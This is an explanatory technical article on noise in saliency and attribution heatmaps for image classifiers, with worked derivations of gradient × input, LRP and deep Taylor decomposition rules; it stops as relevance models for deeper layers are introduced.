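# Input noise in saliency and attribution heatmaps, and deep Taylor decomposition

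## What a heatmap measures and what "noise" means

An attribution heatmap explains one output of a neural network by scoring each pixel of the input image and showing the scores as a second image. When a network labels a photograph "boat", the bright parts of the heatmap mark the pixels that contributed most to that label, so a person can check whether they lie on the boat or on the water around it. Researchers use heatmaps to find out whether a network that performs well on tests does so for the right reasons. Some methods differentiate the network's output, while others, including deep Taylor decomposition, pass the output backwards through the network and divide it up along the way. How far a heatmap can be trusted depends a good deal on noise, and the word "noise" has at least four meanings in this field.

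### From pixels to a class score

An image classifier takes an image as a list of numbers, one per pixel or three per pixel if the image is in colour, and passes them through layers of neurons to produce one number for each class. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a nonlinear function to the total $z$. Training sets the weights and biases. In a ReLU network, the nonlinear function is the rectified linear unit, $\max(0, z)$, which leaves positive totals unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Many image networks also contain max-pooling layers, which shrink the image by keeping only the largest value in each small square.

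The quantity to explain is usually the class score $S_c$, the network's output for class $c$ before the final softmax step converts all the scores into probabilities that sum to one. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, preferred the score, since the probability of "dog" can rise merely because the score for "cat" has fallen. Most later work also uses the score, as do Sarpong and Commey (2026) in their survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*.

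### Two questions about the same score

The saliency map is the gradient of the class score with respect to the input. It has one entry per pixel, which is the rate at which the score changes when that pixel changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Simonyan and colleagues motivated it with a linear classifier, $S_c = w^\top x + b$, where the size of each weight indicates how much the corresponding pixel matters. A deep network is highly nonlinear, but near a given image its class score is approximately linear, with the gradient as the weights. One backward pass computes the whole gradient. For display, Simonyan and colleagues took absolute values and, in colour images, kept the largest of the three channels.

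Gradient × input multiplies each entry of the gradient by the value of the corresponding pixel. For example, take the score $y = 2x_1 - x_2$ at the input $x = (1, 0.5)$, where $y = 1.5$. The gradient is $(2, -1)$, whereas gradient × input is $(2 \cdot 1, -1 \cdot 0.5) = (2, -0.5)$, whose entries add up to the score of 1.5.

The gradient measures how the score would change if an input changed, so raising $x_2$ by 0.1 lowers $y$ by 0.1. Gradient × input measures how much each input contributed to the score: $x_1$ added 2 and $x_2$ subtracted 0.5. For a network that detects cars, *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) describes the first as explaining what would make the image more or less of a car, and the second as explaining what makes it a car. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022)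 points out that the units also differ, since a sensitivity is in units of output per unit of input and a contribution is in units of output.

Inputs ranked by gradient can come out in the opposite order from inputs ranked by contribution to the output. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a model that predicts capital after ten years from two investments, $C = 1.05x_1 + 10x_2$, with \$100,000 in the first and \$1,000 in the second. The gradient is 1.05 for the first investment and 10 for the second, so it ranks the second far higher, which is the right ranking for deciding where to invest another dollar. But the first investment supplied \$105,000 of the final \$115,000.

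Trained networks show the same divergence. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, trained a small ReLU network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, a three-variable model of chaotic convection, and compared several explanation methods at 500 points. Saliency was nearly uncorrelated with gradient × input and related methods, with coefficients between −0.08 and 0.02. This is probably partly because they centred the inputs on zero, and a negative input flips the sign of the product. With signs ignored, the correlation still reached only 0.35.

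In a deep ReLU network without biases, doubling the input doubles the score, and Montavon and colleagues show that gradient × input then adds up exactly to the score, as in the toy example. With biases it generally does not. A pixel with value zero also always gets zero in the heatmap. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a black ball on a white background. If black is coded as 0, the heatmap can never highlight the ball, even if the network recognises it correctly. Gradient × input in effect compares the image with an all-black one, and a different coding of the same colours would give a different heatmap.

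### Four things called noise

Noise in the training data is variation between images that has no bearing on their class. It can be random, like the speckle a camera sensor adds to each pixel separately, or structured, like a shadow that darkens a whole region. A structured pattern that the model must cancel to get the right answer is called a distractor. Noise in the training data affects the weights the network learns, and therefore every heatmap it produces, including those of clean images.

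Added noise is something a researcher does on purpose to a trained network's input, just before computing the heatmap. The weights stay as they were. SmoothGrad, for example, averages the saliency maps of many noisy copies of one image. Others add noise as a test: Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, compare the heatmap of an image with the heatmap of a randomly perturbed copy and count a large difference against the method. (Smilkov and colleagues also tried adding noise to the training images. That changes the weights, so it belongs with noise in the data.)

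An adversarial perturbation is also small, but it is deliberately chosen to change the prediction or the explanation. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) notes that such perturbations can alter a gradient-based explanation while the predicted label stays the same. Random noise of the same size has a much weaker effect when there are many pixels. For a linear score with weight vector $w$ and $d$ inputs, a perturbation of length $\delta$ moves the score by $\delta\lVert w\rVert$ in the worst direction, but typically by only about $\delta\lVert w\rVert/\sqrt{d}$ in a random direction. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, so the worst-case perturbation moves the score nearly 400 times as far as typical random noise. A heatmap that barely changes under random noise may therefore still be easy to manipulate.

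The last meaning of "noise" is graininess in the heatmap itself. Saliency maps tend to have bright pixels next to dark ones, many of them on plain background, in no pattern a viewer can make out. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, calls raw saliency maps noisy in this sense. Even a clean image and a well-trained network will produce this effect. "Grain" is a better word for it, because "noise" suggests that it carries no information.

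### Where the grain comes from

Smilkov and colleagues left open whether a noisy heatmap accurately shows which pixels the network relies on. The network may rely on pixels scattered over the image, in which case the map is accurate. Or the gradient at a single point may be a poor measure of importance.

Their evidence for the second view came from tracking the derivative of the score with respect to one pixel. They took an image, made a copy with Gaussian noise too faint for a person to notice (standard deviation 0.01), and moved from one to the other in small steps. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the derivative fluctuated sharply, by amounts that were significant even compared with the largest entry of the whole gradient.

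A single neuron shows how this can happen. Suppose its output is $\max(0, 2x_1 - x_2)$ and $x_1$ is fixed at 0.5. At $x_2 = 0.99$ the output is 0.01 and the gradient is $(2, -1)$. At $x_2 = 1.01$ the output is 0, only 0.01 lower, but the gradient is now $(0, 0)$. A deep ReLU network contains many such neurons, and a tiny change in the input can switch several of them on or off at once.

Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, tested whether the noisy pixels in a saliency map are relevant to the classification. They replaced the upper left corner of every training image in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with a 10 × 10 patch of uniform random values. The patch could not help identify the class, and a convolutional network trained on these images had almost the same test accuracy as before. The saliency maps were still nonzero on the patch, and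 Kim and colleagues concluded that saliency maps can assign importance to irrelevant pixels.

That conclusion confuses what is informative in the data with what the network responds to. The patch contains no information about the class, so the map is a bad guide to what is informative. But a nonzero gradient on the patch means that the score does respond to it, and the map shows this correctly. Kim and colleagues' own explanation, that networks fail to filter out irrelevant features during the forward pass, is consistent with the map being accurate. They also caution that some of the noise may have other causes.

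Two later papers attribute the grain to the network's architecture but reach opposite conclusions. In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) trained networks that differed only in their activation function, which ranged from a heavily rounded ReLU to one nearly as sharp as the original. Across three image datasets, with ten random initialisations each, sharper activation functions produced gradients with more fine detail on average. They interpret the grain as a sign that the network itself depends on fine, high-frequency detail. If so, a heatmap that is smoothed afterwards describes a smoother network than the one in use.

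Muzellec and colleagues treat the same fine detail as contamination. In a ResNet50, a standard image network, they found that it increases sharply at each max-pooling layer on the backward pass. An untrained copy of the network showed a similar pattern, so this part of the fine detail cannot reflect anything the network has learned. Replacing max-pooling with average-pooling reduced it. After filtering the fine detail out of the gradient, they could still predict how small changes to the input affect the score almost as well as with the full gradient.

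These findings are compatible. A network with ReLUs and max-pooling has a jagged gradient, and the grain in a heatmap accurately reflects it. But the grain helps little in predicting how the score responds to the changes Muzellec and colleagues tried, and someone who wants to know which part of a picture mattered can reasonably regard it as a defect. It is still unsettled how much of the grain in a given heatmap encodes something the network learned, and *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes this as uncertain.

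### Stability and faithfulness

Stability is how little a heatmap changes when the input changes slightly. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, measure the lack of it by max-sensitivity, the largest change in the heatmap $\Phi$ over all inputs $y$ within a distance $r$ of the original $x$:

$$\max_{\lVert y - x\rVert \le r} \lVert \Phi(y) - \Phi(x)\rVert.$$

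Faithfulness is how well a heatmap reflects what the network computes. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) finds many ways of making this precise, most of which change the inputs that the heatmap marks as important and watch the output. Muzellec and colleagues, for instance, delete pixels in order of their scores and see how quickly the predicted probability falls, then insert them into a blank image and see how quickly it recovers. Yeh and colleagues define infidelity, which is zero for a perfectly faithful map. Subtract a random perturbation $I$ from the input, use the heatmap to predict the drop in the output $f$, and average the squared error:

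$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(I^\top \Phi(x) - \left(f(x) - f(x - I)\right)\right)^2\right].$$

A method that returns the same heatmap for every image, such as a bright disc in the middle, has a max-sensitivity of zero and is therefore perfectly stable. The heatmap may even look plausible, since photographers tend to put the subject in the centre. But the method would return the same disc for a network with random weights.

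A small ReLU network shows that no fixed heatmap avoids the problem. Let $f(x) = \max(x_1, x_2)$ for non-negative inputs, which two neurons compute as $\max(0, x_2) + \max(0, x_1 - x_2)$. Near $(3, 1)$ the output depends only on $x_1$, and near $(1, 3)$ only on $x_2$. Suppose the heatmap is $(a, b)$ everywhere, and we perturb each input independently with mean zero and variance $s^2$, by amounts small enough that the larger input stays larger. The infidelity is $s^2\left((a-1)^2 + b^2\right)$ at the first point and $s^2\left(a^2 + (b-1)^2\right)$ at the second. The first expression is zero only for the heatmap $(1, 0)$, and the second only for $(0, 1)$. The best compromise, $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$, leaves an infidelity of $s^2/2$ at both points.

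Yeh and colleagues call the constant explanation vacuous for this reason, and *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) adds a condition to rule it out before proving anything about stability. (A purely linear score is the exception. Its gradient is the same at every input, and rightly so.)

Faithfulness does not guarantee stability either. The function $\max(x_1, x_2)$ outputs 1 at both $(1, 0.99)$ and $(0.99, 1)$. Its gradient has zero infidelity at both points, but flips from $(1, 0)$ at the first to $(0, 1)$ at the second.

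Relevance propagation starts with the class score at the output and passes it back one layer at a time, without using the gradient of the whole network. Each neuron divides its share of the score, called its relevance, among the neurons that feed into it, using a formula called the propagation rule. If every neuron passes back exactly as much relevance as it received, the relevances of the pixels add up to the class score.

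## Root points and the rules derived from them

Many propagation rules meet the condition that each neuron passes back exactly as much relevance as it received. Deep Taylor decomposition derives its rules from the first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a function by its value and gradient at a reference point. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Montavon, Bach and colleagues, 2015) starts with the expansion of a whole network and then replaces it with a separate expansion for each neuron, which needs only a few lines of algebra.

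### Expanding the whole network

Let $f(x)$ be an output that is zero when an object is absent from the image $x$ and positive when it is present. A root point $\tilde x$ is an input with $f(\tilde x) = 0$. The expansion around it is

$$f(x) = f(\tilde x) + \sum_p \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_p}\Big|_{\tilde x}\,(x_p - \tilde x_p) + \varepsilon,$$

where the first term is zero and $\varepsilon$ stands for all the higher-order terms. Each term of the sum belongs to one pixel $p$ and serves as that pixel's relevance. The heatmap is

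$$R(x) = \nabla f(\tilde x) \odot (x - \tilde x),$$

where $\odot$ means multiplication element by element. Most of the terms in $\varepsilon$ involve several pixels at once and are hard to divide among them, so the heatmap leaves them out.

The heatmap compares the image $x$ with a root point $\tilde x$. Montavon and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a building, where the root point is the same photograph with the building blurred. The difference $x - \tilde x$ is zero on the surrounding trees and sky, so these get no relevance, however sensitive the network is to them. A good root point removes the object and otherwise stays as close to the image as possible.

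If the reference point is not a root, part of the score goes unexplained. For example, a neuron with output $\max(0, 2x_1 - x_2)$ gives 1.5 at the input $(1, 0.5)$. A small step against the gradient leads to $(0.98, 0.51)$. Expanding around that point gives relevances of 0.04 and 0.01, and the other 1.45 stays in the constant term. The relevances are in the ratio 4:1, as are the squares of the gradient's entries. Montavon and colleagues show that sensitivity analysis, which uses the squared gradient as a heatmap, is an expansion of this kind.

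The obvious choice of root point is the root nearest to the image, which minimises $\lVert \xi - x\rVert^2$ over all permitted inputs $\xi$ with $f(\xi) = 0$. If $f$ crosses zero smoothly, the gradient at that root and the line from the root to the image are both perpendicular to the surface of roots. They therefore point the same way, and no pixel gets negative relevance.

In a deep network, the nearest root is hard to find. The minimisation is generally non-convex, so an iterative search can get stuck, and every step requires another pass through the network. Even if the search succeeds, the root may be useless, because looking for the smallest change that removes a prediction is a standard way to construct an adversarial perturbation, and the result can look identical to the original image. In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*,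 which introduced LRP, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) warned that such a root gives an uninformative heatmap. They also considered searching along the straight line from the image to its nearest neighbour in another class, but natural images are so sparse in the space of possible images that this line soon passes through inputs that don't look like photographs.

Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, point out a more general problem. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and is linear within each one. The first-order expansion is exact if the root lies in the same region as the image, but otherwise its error is unbounded. In the worst case, the number of regions grows exponentially with depth, so the region containing a given image can be very small. They argue that this restriction also applies to deep Taylor decomposition.

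ReLU networks without biases are an exception. Multiplying the image by a small positive number leaves every neuron on or off as before, so the scaled image lies in the same region, and its score is almost zero. In their 2017 tutorial, Montavon and colleagues use this nearly black image as the root, which gives a heatmap equal to gradient × input. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) also describes gradient × input as a first-order Taylor attribution with zero as its reference point. Some of these relevances may be negative, and the heatmap retains the gradient's noise.

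### Three properties and two useless heatmaps

Montavon and colleagues define three properties that a heatmapping method may have:

- It is conservative if the relevances add up to the output for every image: $\sum_p R_p(x) = f(x)$.
- It is positive if no relevance is ever negative: $R_p(x) \ge 0$.
- It is consistent if it is both conservative and positive.

A consistent method must return a blank heatmap when the output is zero, because it has no negative relevances to cancel positive ones. Sensitivity analysis is positive but not conservative, while gradient × input is conservative in a ReLU network without biases, but not positive.

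A method can be consistent without showing which pixels mattered. Two trivial examples are spreading the output evenly over all $d$ pixels, $R_p(x) = f(x)/d$, and assigning all of it to the first pixel. Both are consistent for every network with a non-negative output. Montavon and colleagues accept that no practical list of properties will single out the meaningful heatmaps, and they rely on the choice of algorithm for the rest.

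Whether positivity is desirable is debatable. Earlier the same year, Bach and colleagues had given an example of a problem with positive heatmaps. They divided a linear classifier's output among the inputs in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution. For $2x_1 - x_2$ at $(1, 0.5)$, the contributions are 2 and −0.5, so the relevances are 1.2 and 0.3. Every input then appears to support the prediction, which they considered unrealistic for many classification problems. Montavon and colleagues present positivity as the assumption that the model contains no contradictory evidence. This assumption suits a detector that adds up signs of an object better than it suits a classifier that weighs evidence for and against a class.

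### A network with one hidden layer

Deep Taylor decomposition replaces the one difficult search with many easy ones. The simplest case is a network whose hidden neurons each detect a feature and whose output neuron adds up the detections:

$$x_j = \max\Big(0, \sum_i x_i w_{ij} + b_j\Big), \qquad x_k = \sum_j x_j, \qquad b_j \le 0.$$

Here $i$ indexes the pixels and $j$ the hidden neurons. The biases are never positive, so an input of all zeros turns off every hidden neuron, and at least one root always exists.

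The derivation starts by setting the relevance of the output neuron equal to its value, $R_k = x_k$. It then expands $R_k$ as a function of the hidden neurons. At a root the hidden values must add up to zero, and since a ReLU cannot output a negative number, they must all be zero. The derivative of the sum with respect to each $x_j$ is 1, so the relevance of a hidden neuron is simply its own value:

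$$R_j = 1 \cdot (x_j - 0) = x_j.$$

The second step expands each $R_j = \max(0, \sum_i x_i w_{ij} + b_j)$ as a function of the pixels. A neuron that is off has no relevance to pass on. For a neuron that is on, the nearest point in any direction where its output reaches zero lies on the plane $\sum_i \tilde x_i w_{ij} + b_j = 0$. Each hidden neuron has a different plane and therefore its own root.

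The ReLU has a kink on this plane. On one side its gradient is zero, which would make every heatmap blank, and on the other it is the weight vector, which deep Taylor decomposition uses. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2016), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, justify this choice by placing the root just short of the plane, where the output is still slightly positive. The neuron is linear between this root and the image, so the expansion has no higher-order terms.

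To choose a point on the plane, start at the image and move in some direction $v$, so that $\tilde x = x + t v$. Putting this into the equation of the plane gives $t = -R_j / \sum_i v_i w_{ij}$. Multiplying $x - \tilde x$ by the weights and adding up over all hidden neurons then gives the general formula

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{v_i^{(j)} w_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} v_{i'}^{(j)} w_{i'j}}\, R_j,$$

where $v^{(j)}$ is the direction chosen for neuron $j$. The fractions for each neuron add up to one whatever the direction, so every rule of this form is conservative. The length of $v$ cancels out.

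### Choosing the direction

Montavon and colleagues base the direction on the inputs a layer can receive. If any real number is possible, they take the nearest point on the plane, which lies in the direction of the weight vector. Setting $v = w$ gives the $w^2$-rule:

$$R_i = \sum_j R_j\,\frac{w_{ij}^2}{\lVert w_j\rVert^2},$$

where $\lVert w_j\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared weights of neuron $j$.

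If the inputs are restricted, the nearest root may be an impossible input. Suppose a neuron has weights $(1, 2)$ and no bias and receives $(1, 0)$ from a ReLU layer. Its nearest root is $(0.8, -0.4)$, but a ReLU layer cannot output −0.4. The $w^2$-rule also gives 80% of the relevance to the second input, even though that input is zero. The other rules avoid impossible roots by restricting the search to the segment between the actual input and a permitted input at which the neuron is certain to be off.

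For non-negative inputs, such as the outputs of a ReLU layer, the far end of the segment has all inputs with positive weights set to zero and the others unchanged. No remaining contribution is positive, and neither is the bias, so the neuron is off. This gives the $z^+$-rule, in which $w_{ij}^+$ is the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}^+}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'} w_{i'j}^+}\, R_j.$$

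In the example just given, the $z^+$-rule gives all the relevance to the first input.

Pixels have both a lowest possible value $l_i \le 0$ and a highest possible value $h_i \ge 0$. Here the far end is the worst possible image for the neuron, with every positively weighted pixel at its minimum and every negatively weighted pixel at its maximum. The result is the $z^{\mathcal B}$-rule, named after the box $\mathcal B$ of permitted pixel values. With $w_{ij}^-$ for the negative part of the weight, pixel $i$ contributes $q_{ij}$ more to the neuron than it would at its worst value, and the rule divides the relevance in proportion to these amounts:

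$$q_{ij} = (x_i - l_i)\,w_{ij}^+ + (x_i - h_i)\,w_{ij}^-, \qquad R_i = \sum_j R_j\,\frac{q_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} q_{i'j}}.$$

The z-rule, which is older than deep Taylor decomposition, also fits the scheme. Its segment runs from the input to zero, so the direction is the input itself, $v = x$:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'} w_{i'j}}\, R_j.$$

If the bias is zero, the neuron stays active until the end of the segment, and the root is zero. *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors* (Kindermans, Müller and colleagues, 2016) describes the rule this way.

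The $w^2$-, $z^+$- and $z^{\mathcal B}$-rules are all consistent, since none of their fractions can be negative. The z-rule is only conservative, because $x_i w_{ij}$ can have either sign. The z-, $z^+$- and $z^{\mathcal B}$-rules also require that the biases not be positive. If the neuron $\max(0, 2x_1 - x_2)$ had a bias of +1, it would still output 0.5 at $(0, 0.5)$, the far end of the $z^+$-rule's segment for the input $(1, 0.5)$, so the segment would contain no root.

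### One neuron under every rule

Consider that neuron again, with weights $(2, -1)$, bias 0, input $(1, 0.5)$ and output 1.5. The $w^2$-rule moves in the direction $(2, -1)$, for which $\sum_i v_i w_i = 5$. The step is therefore $t = -1.5/5 = -0.3$, and the root is $(1 - 0.6,\ 0.5 + 0.3) = (0.4, 0.8)$. The relevances are $2 \cdot (1 - 0.4) = 1.2$ and $-1 \cdot (0.5 - 0.8) = 0.3$. The same calculation for the other rules gives:

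| Rule | Direction $v$ | Root $\tilde x$ | Relevance of $x_1$ and $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $w^2$ | $(2, -1)$ | $(0.4, 0.8)$ | 1.2 and 0.3 |
| $z^+$ | $(1, 0)$ | $(0.25, 0.5)$ | 1.5 and 0 |
| $z^{\mathcal B}$, bounds −1 and 1 | $(2, -0.5)$ | $(1/3, 2/3)$ | 1.33 and 0.17 |
| z | $(1, 0.5)$ | $(0, 0)$ | 2 and −0.5 |

Each pair of relevances adds up to 1.5, so we can't use conservation to choose between the rules, and only the z-rule violates positivity.

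Although $x_2$ has a negative weight, it gets positive relevance under two of the rules because relevance measures a difference from the root. Positive and negative relevance can both be correct, since the rules use different roots. At the root of the $w^2$-rule, $x_2$ is 0.8. In the actual input it is 0.5, and this lower value raises the neuron's total by 0.3. The z-rule compares $x_2$ with zero, and relative to zero, a value of 0.5 lowers the total by 0.5, so the relevance is $-0.5$.

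For any relevances $r_1$ and $r_2$ that add up to 1.5, the root $(1 - r_1/2,\ 0.5 + r_2)$ produces that split between the two inputs. The root $(0.625, 1.25)$ gives each input 0.75, and the root $(1, 2)$ gives everything to $x_2$, the input with the negative weight. So even the two trivial heatmaps are valid Taylor decompositions for this neuron.

The permitted inputs narrow the choice somewhat. If inputs must lie between −1 and 1, neither of these roots is allowed, and a positive heatmap must assign at least 1 to $x_1$. But if inputs only have to be non-negative, both roots are allowed, and so is every other positive division of the 1.5. Sixt and Landgraf make the same objection more generally, arguing that the input domain does not determine a unique root and concluding that there is no principled way to choose one.

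The $z^{\mathcal B}$-rule also depends on the pixel range a researcher specifies. With bounds of 0 and 1 instead of −1 and 1, its direction becomes $(1, -0.5)$, which is parallel to the weights, and the relevances change from 1.33 and 0.17 to 1.2 and 0.3, even though the neuron and the input are the same. *Layer-Wise Modality Decomposition for Interpretable Multimodal Sensor Fusion* (2025) names the root point and the redistribution of the bias as the two core design choices in deep Taylor decomposition. Kindermans and colleagues propose choosing the direction by what varies with the task in the data, which makes the root an assumption about noise.

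Montavon and colleagues compared some of the rules on a network with one hidden layer of 400 neurons. Each image was 28 by 56 pixels and showed two handwritten digits side by side. They trained the network to output 100 if one of the digits was between 0 and 3, and 0 otherwise. A good heatmap should therefore highlight that digit and ignore its neighbour, which was always between 4 and 9.

All the methods placed most of the relevance on the right digit. Expanding the whole network around an approximate nearest root (the nearest point at which the output fell below a tenth of its original value) lost a large part of the relevance. The $w^2$- and $z^{\mathcal B}$-rules lost none, as the theory predicts. The $w^2$-rule's heatmaps were blurred and lined up poorly with the digit's strokes, as might be expected from a rule that divides a hidden neuron's relevance in the same proportions whatever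 the pixel values. The $z^{\mathcal B}$-rule's heatmaps were also blurred, but they covered the whole digit and followed its shape. Apart from the relevance totals, these are judgements by eye, and a heatmap can match a digit's shape without reflecting how the network computed its output.

### The z-rule and gradient × input

In networks whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs and max-pooling, the z-rule gives the same heatmap as gradient × input. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues proved this for LRP in *Not Just A Black Box* (2016), and Kindermans and colleagues proved it by induction. Both proofs need the biases in the denominator. The simplest way to include them is to treat each bias as an extra input with a constant value of 1 and a weight of $b_j$. The sum $\sum_i x_i w_{ij}$ then equals the output $x_j$ of any ReLU neuron that is on.

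The claim is that in every layer the relevance of a neuron is its value times the gradient of the class score $f$ with respect to it:

$$R_i = x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}.$$

At the output this is true by definition, since the relevance there is $f$ and the derivative of $f$ with respect to itself is 1. Now suppose it is true for one layer, and consider the layer below. A neuron $j$ that is on passes the following amount to its input $i$:

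$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{x_j}\cdot x_j\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j} = x_i w_{ij}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}.$$

The value $x_j$ has cancelled out. A neuron that is off has a value of zero, so it has no relevance to pass on, and it adds nothing to the gradient either. Adding up over the neurons that are on gives

$$R_i = x_i \sum_{j\ \text{on}} w_{ij}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j} = x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i},$$

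where the last step is the chain rule.

A max-pooling neuron passes all its relevance to its largest input. That input has the same value as the pooling neuron, and the derivative is 1 for it and 0 for the others, so the claim holds here too. Repeating the argument layer by layer leads down to the pixels. $\blacksquare$

The step for max-pooling relies on the winner-take-all treatment that Bach and colleagues used. Montavon and colleagues instead divide a pooling neuron's relevance in proportion to its inputs, and the two heatmaps then differ.

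To see what the proof implies, take $\max(x_1, x_2)$ again, built from the neurons $\max(0, x_2)$ and $\max(0, x_1 - x_2)$. At $(3, 1)$ their outputs, and hence their relevances, are 1 and 2. The z-rule passes back $(0, 1)$ from the first neuron and $(3, -1)$ from the second, for a total of $(3, 0)$. The gradient is $(1, 0)$, so gradient × input is also $(3, 0)$. The $z^+$-rule gives $(2, 1)$ and the $w^2$-rule gives $(1, 2)$. The $w^2$-rule assigns two thirds of the output to $x_2$, even though a small change in $x_2$ has no effect on the output.

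In their 2017 tutorial, Montavon and colleagues compute the same function with a different network, which takes half the sum of $\max(0, x_1 - x_2)$, $\max(0, x_2 - x_1)$ and $\max(0, x_1 + x_2)$. The z-rule again gives $(3, 0)$ because the gradient depends only on the function, but the $z^+$-rule now gives $(2.5, 0.5)$ instead of $(2, 1)$. Two networks with identical outputs for every non-negative input can therefore have different heatmaps under the $z^+$-rule. Sarpong and Commey caution that LRP is independent of the implementation only for standard rules on particular families of architecture, and this example suggests that even each standard rule needs to be checked separately.

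The restriction to ReLUs also matters. For another activation function $g$, the z-rule replaces the slope of $g$ at the neuron's total $z$ with the ratio $g(z)/z$, which Ancona and colleagues interpret as the average slope between 0 and $z$. For an active ReLU, the slope and the ratio are both 1. For the S-shaped function tanh at $z = 2$, the slope is only 0.07 but the average slope is 0.48, so the z-rule passes back about seven times as much relevance as gradient × input would.

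The z-rule also has two versions, which treat biases differently. Adding a bias of −0.5 to the neuron with weights $(2, -1)$ lowers its output at $(1, 0.5)$ to 1. The deep Taylor version leaves the bias out of the denominator. Its root is $(1/3, 1/6)$, and the relevances are 1.33 and −0.33, which add up to 1. The version in the proof includes the bias, and assigns 2 and −0.5 to the two inputs and −0.5 to the bias. This matches gradient × input, but the relevances of the two inputs add up to 1.5, more than the output. When the bias is nonzero, a researcher therefore has to choose between conservation over the pixels and equality with gradient × input.

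Where the equivalence holds, the z-rule has the same weaknesses as gradient × input, including grainy heatmaps and zero relevance for black pixels. Kindermans and colleagues point out that a network of this kind acts on any one image as a linear function. The main strength of both methods is that they list the terms of that function exactly.

### Relevance propagation before deep Taylor decomposition

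The idea of propagating relevance is older than either method. Montavon and colleagues' 2017 tutorial credits Landecker and colleagues with proposing it for hierarchical networks. Bach and colleagues turned it into LRP, which they defined by a set of constraints rather than an algorithm. The main constraint is that relevance is conserved at every neuron. They stressed that many solutions satisfy these constraints and that some are meaningless.

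The z-rule, the first of several proposed solutions, treats the products $x_i w_{ij}$ as a sensible measure of how much each input contributed. When positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, its denominator is close to zero and the relevances can become very large. If the z-rule applies all the way up to the output, the small denominators cancel as in the proof, and Shrikumar and colleagues show that gradient × input gives the same result without the numerical instability. The ε-rule moves the denominator away from zero by a small constant ε, which absorbs some of the relevance. For the neuron with output 1.5, an unusually large ε of 0.5 gives relevances of 1.5 and −0.375, so a quarter of the relevance disappears.

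Another solution, the αβ-rule, treats positive and negative contributions separately. In the form that later papers use, and without biases, it is

$$R_i = \sum_j \left(\alpha\,\frac{(x_i w_{ij})^+}{\sum_{i'} (x_{i'} w_{i'j})^+} - \beta\,\frac{(x_i w_{ij})^-}{\sum_{i'} (x_{i'} w_{i'j})^-}\right) R_j, \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1.$$

With $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, a common setting, the same neuron's inputs get 3 and −1.5. The sum is correct, but the inputs actually contributed 2 and −0.5. The constraints give no reason to prefer this setting over another, and in practice researchers picked the values that gave good heatmaps.

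Bach and colleagues also described Taylor decomposition as an alternative to LRP. They noted that applying it one layer at a time would approximate relevance propagation, and they considered it an advantage of LRP that it needs no second point besides the image. Montavon and colleagues instead derived the propagation rules from that second point. For non-negative inputs, their $z^+$-rule is the αβ-rule with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, so they had derived a setting that was already in use. They also derived two new rules for the first layer, the $w^2$- and $z^{\mathcal B}$-rules, and proved all three consistent for the one-layer network.

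The setting $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$, however, gives the example neuron relevances of 3 and −1.5, which require the root $(-0.5, -1)$, and no ReLU layer could produce that root. If we accept that a root must be a possible input, deep Taylor decomposition gives a reason to reject some rules. It does not determine which of the remaining rules to use, because it only replaces the choice of a rule with the choice of a root.

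Researchers now often use different rules in different layers of the same network. One of them is the γ-rule, which strengthens positive weights by an adjustable amount and approaches the $z^+$-rule as that amount grows. Sarpong and Commey report that such combinations are more faithful in experiments than any single rule, and Higgs and colleagues ask researchers to justify the choice for each layer. The derivation above justifies the rules only for a single hidden layer, where a neuron's relevance equals its output. Deeper in a network, a neuron's relevance also depends on all the layers above it, and the same formulas apply only under a further assumption about that dependence.

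## Deep Taylor decomposition in image classifiers

In a network with two hidden layers, a neuron in the first layer receives shares of relevance from many neurons in the second. Each share depends on the upper weights and on the outputs of neighbouring neurons. A Taylor expansion needs a formula for how this relevance changes with the layer below, but there is no simple formula for this.

Samek, Arras and colleagues point out in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks* that the activations of one layer determine everything above it, including the relevance that is passed back down, so this relevance is a function of those activations. But the function contains the upper part of the network twice, once forwards and once backwards, so it is no easier to expand than the network itself. Montavon and colleagues therefore replace it with a simpler function, called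 a relevance model. They propose two such models, both built like the one-layer network so that the rules derived for that network still apply.

### Two relevance models

The min-max model is a small network trained to predict the relevance $R_k$ of a neuron from the activations $x_i$ in the layer below:

$$y_j = \max\Big(0, \sum_i x_i v_{ij} + a_j\Big), \qquad \hat R_k = \sum_j y_j, \qquad a_j = \min\Big(0, \sum_l R_l v_{lj} + d_j\Big).$$

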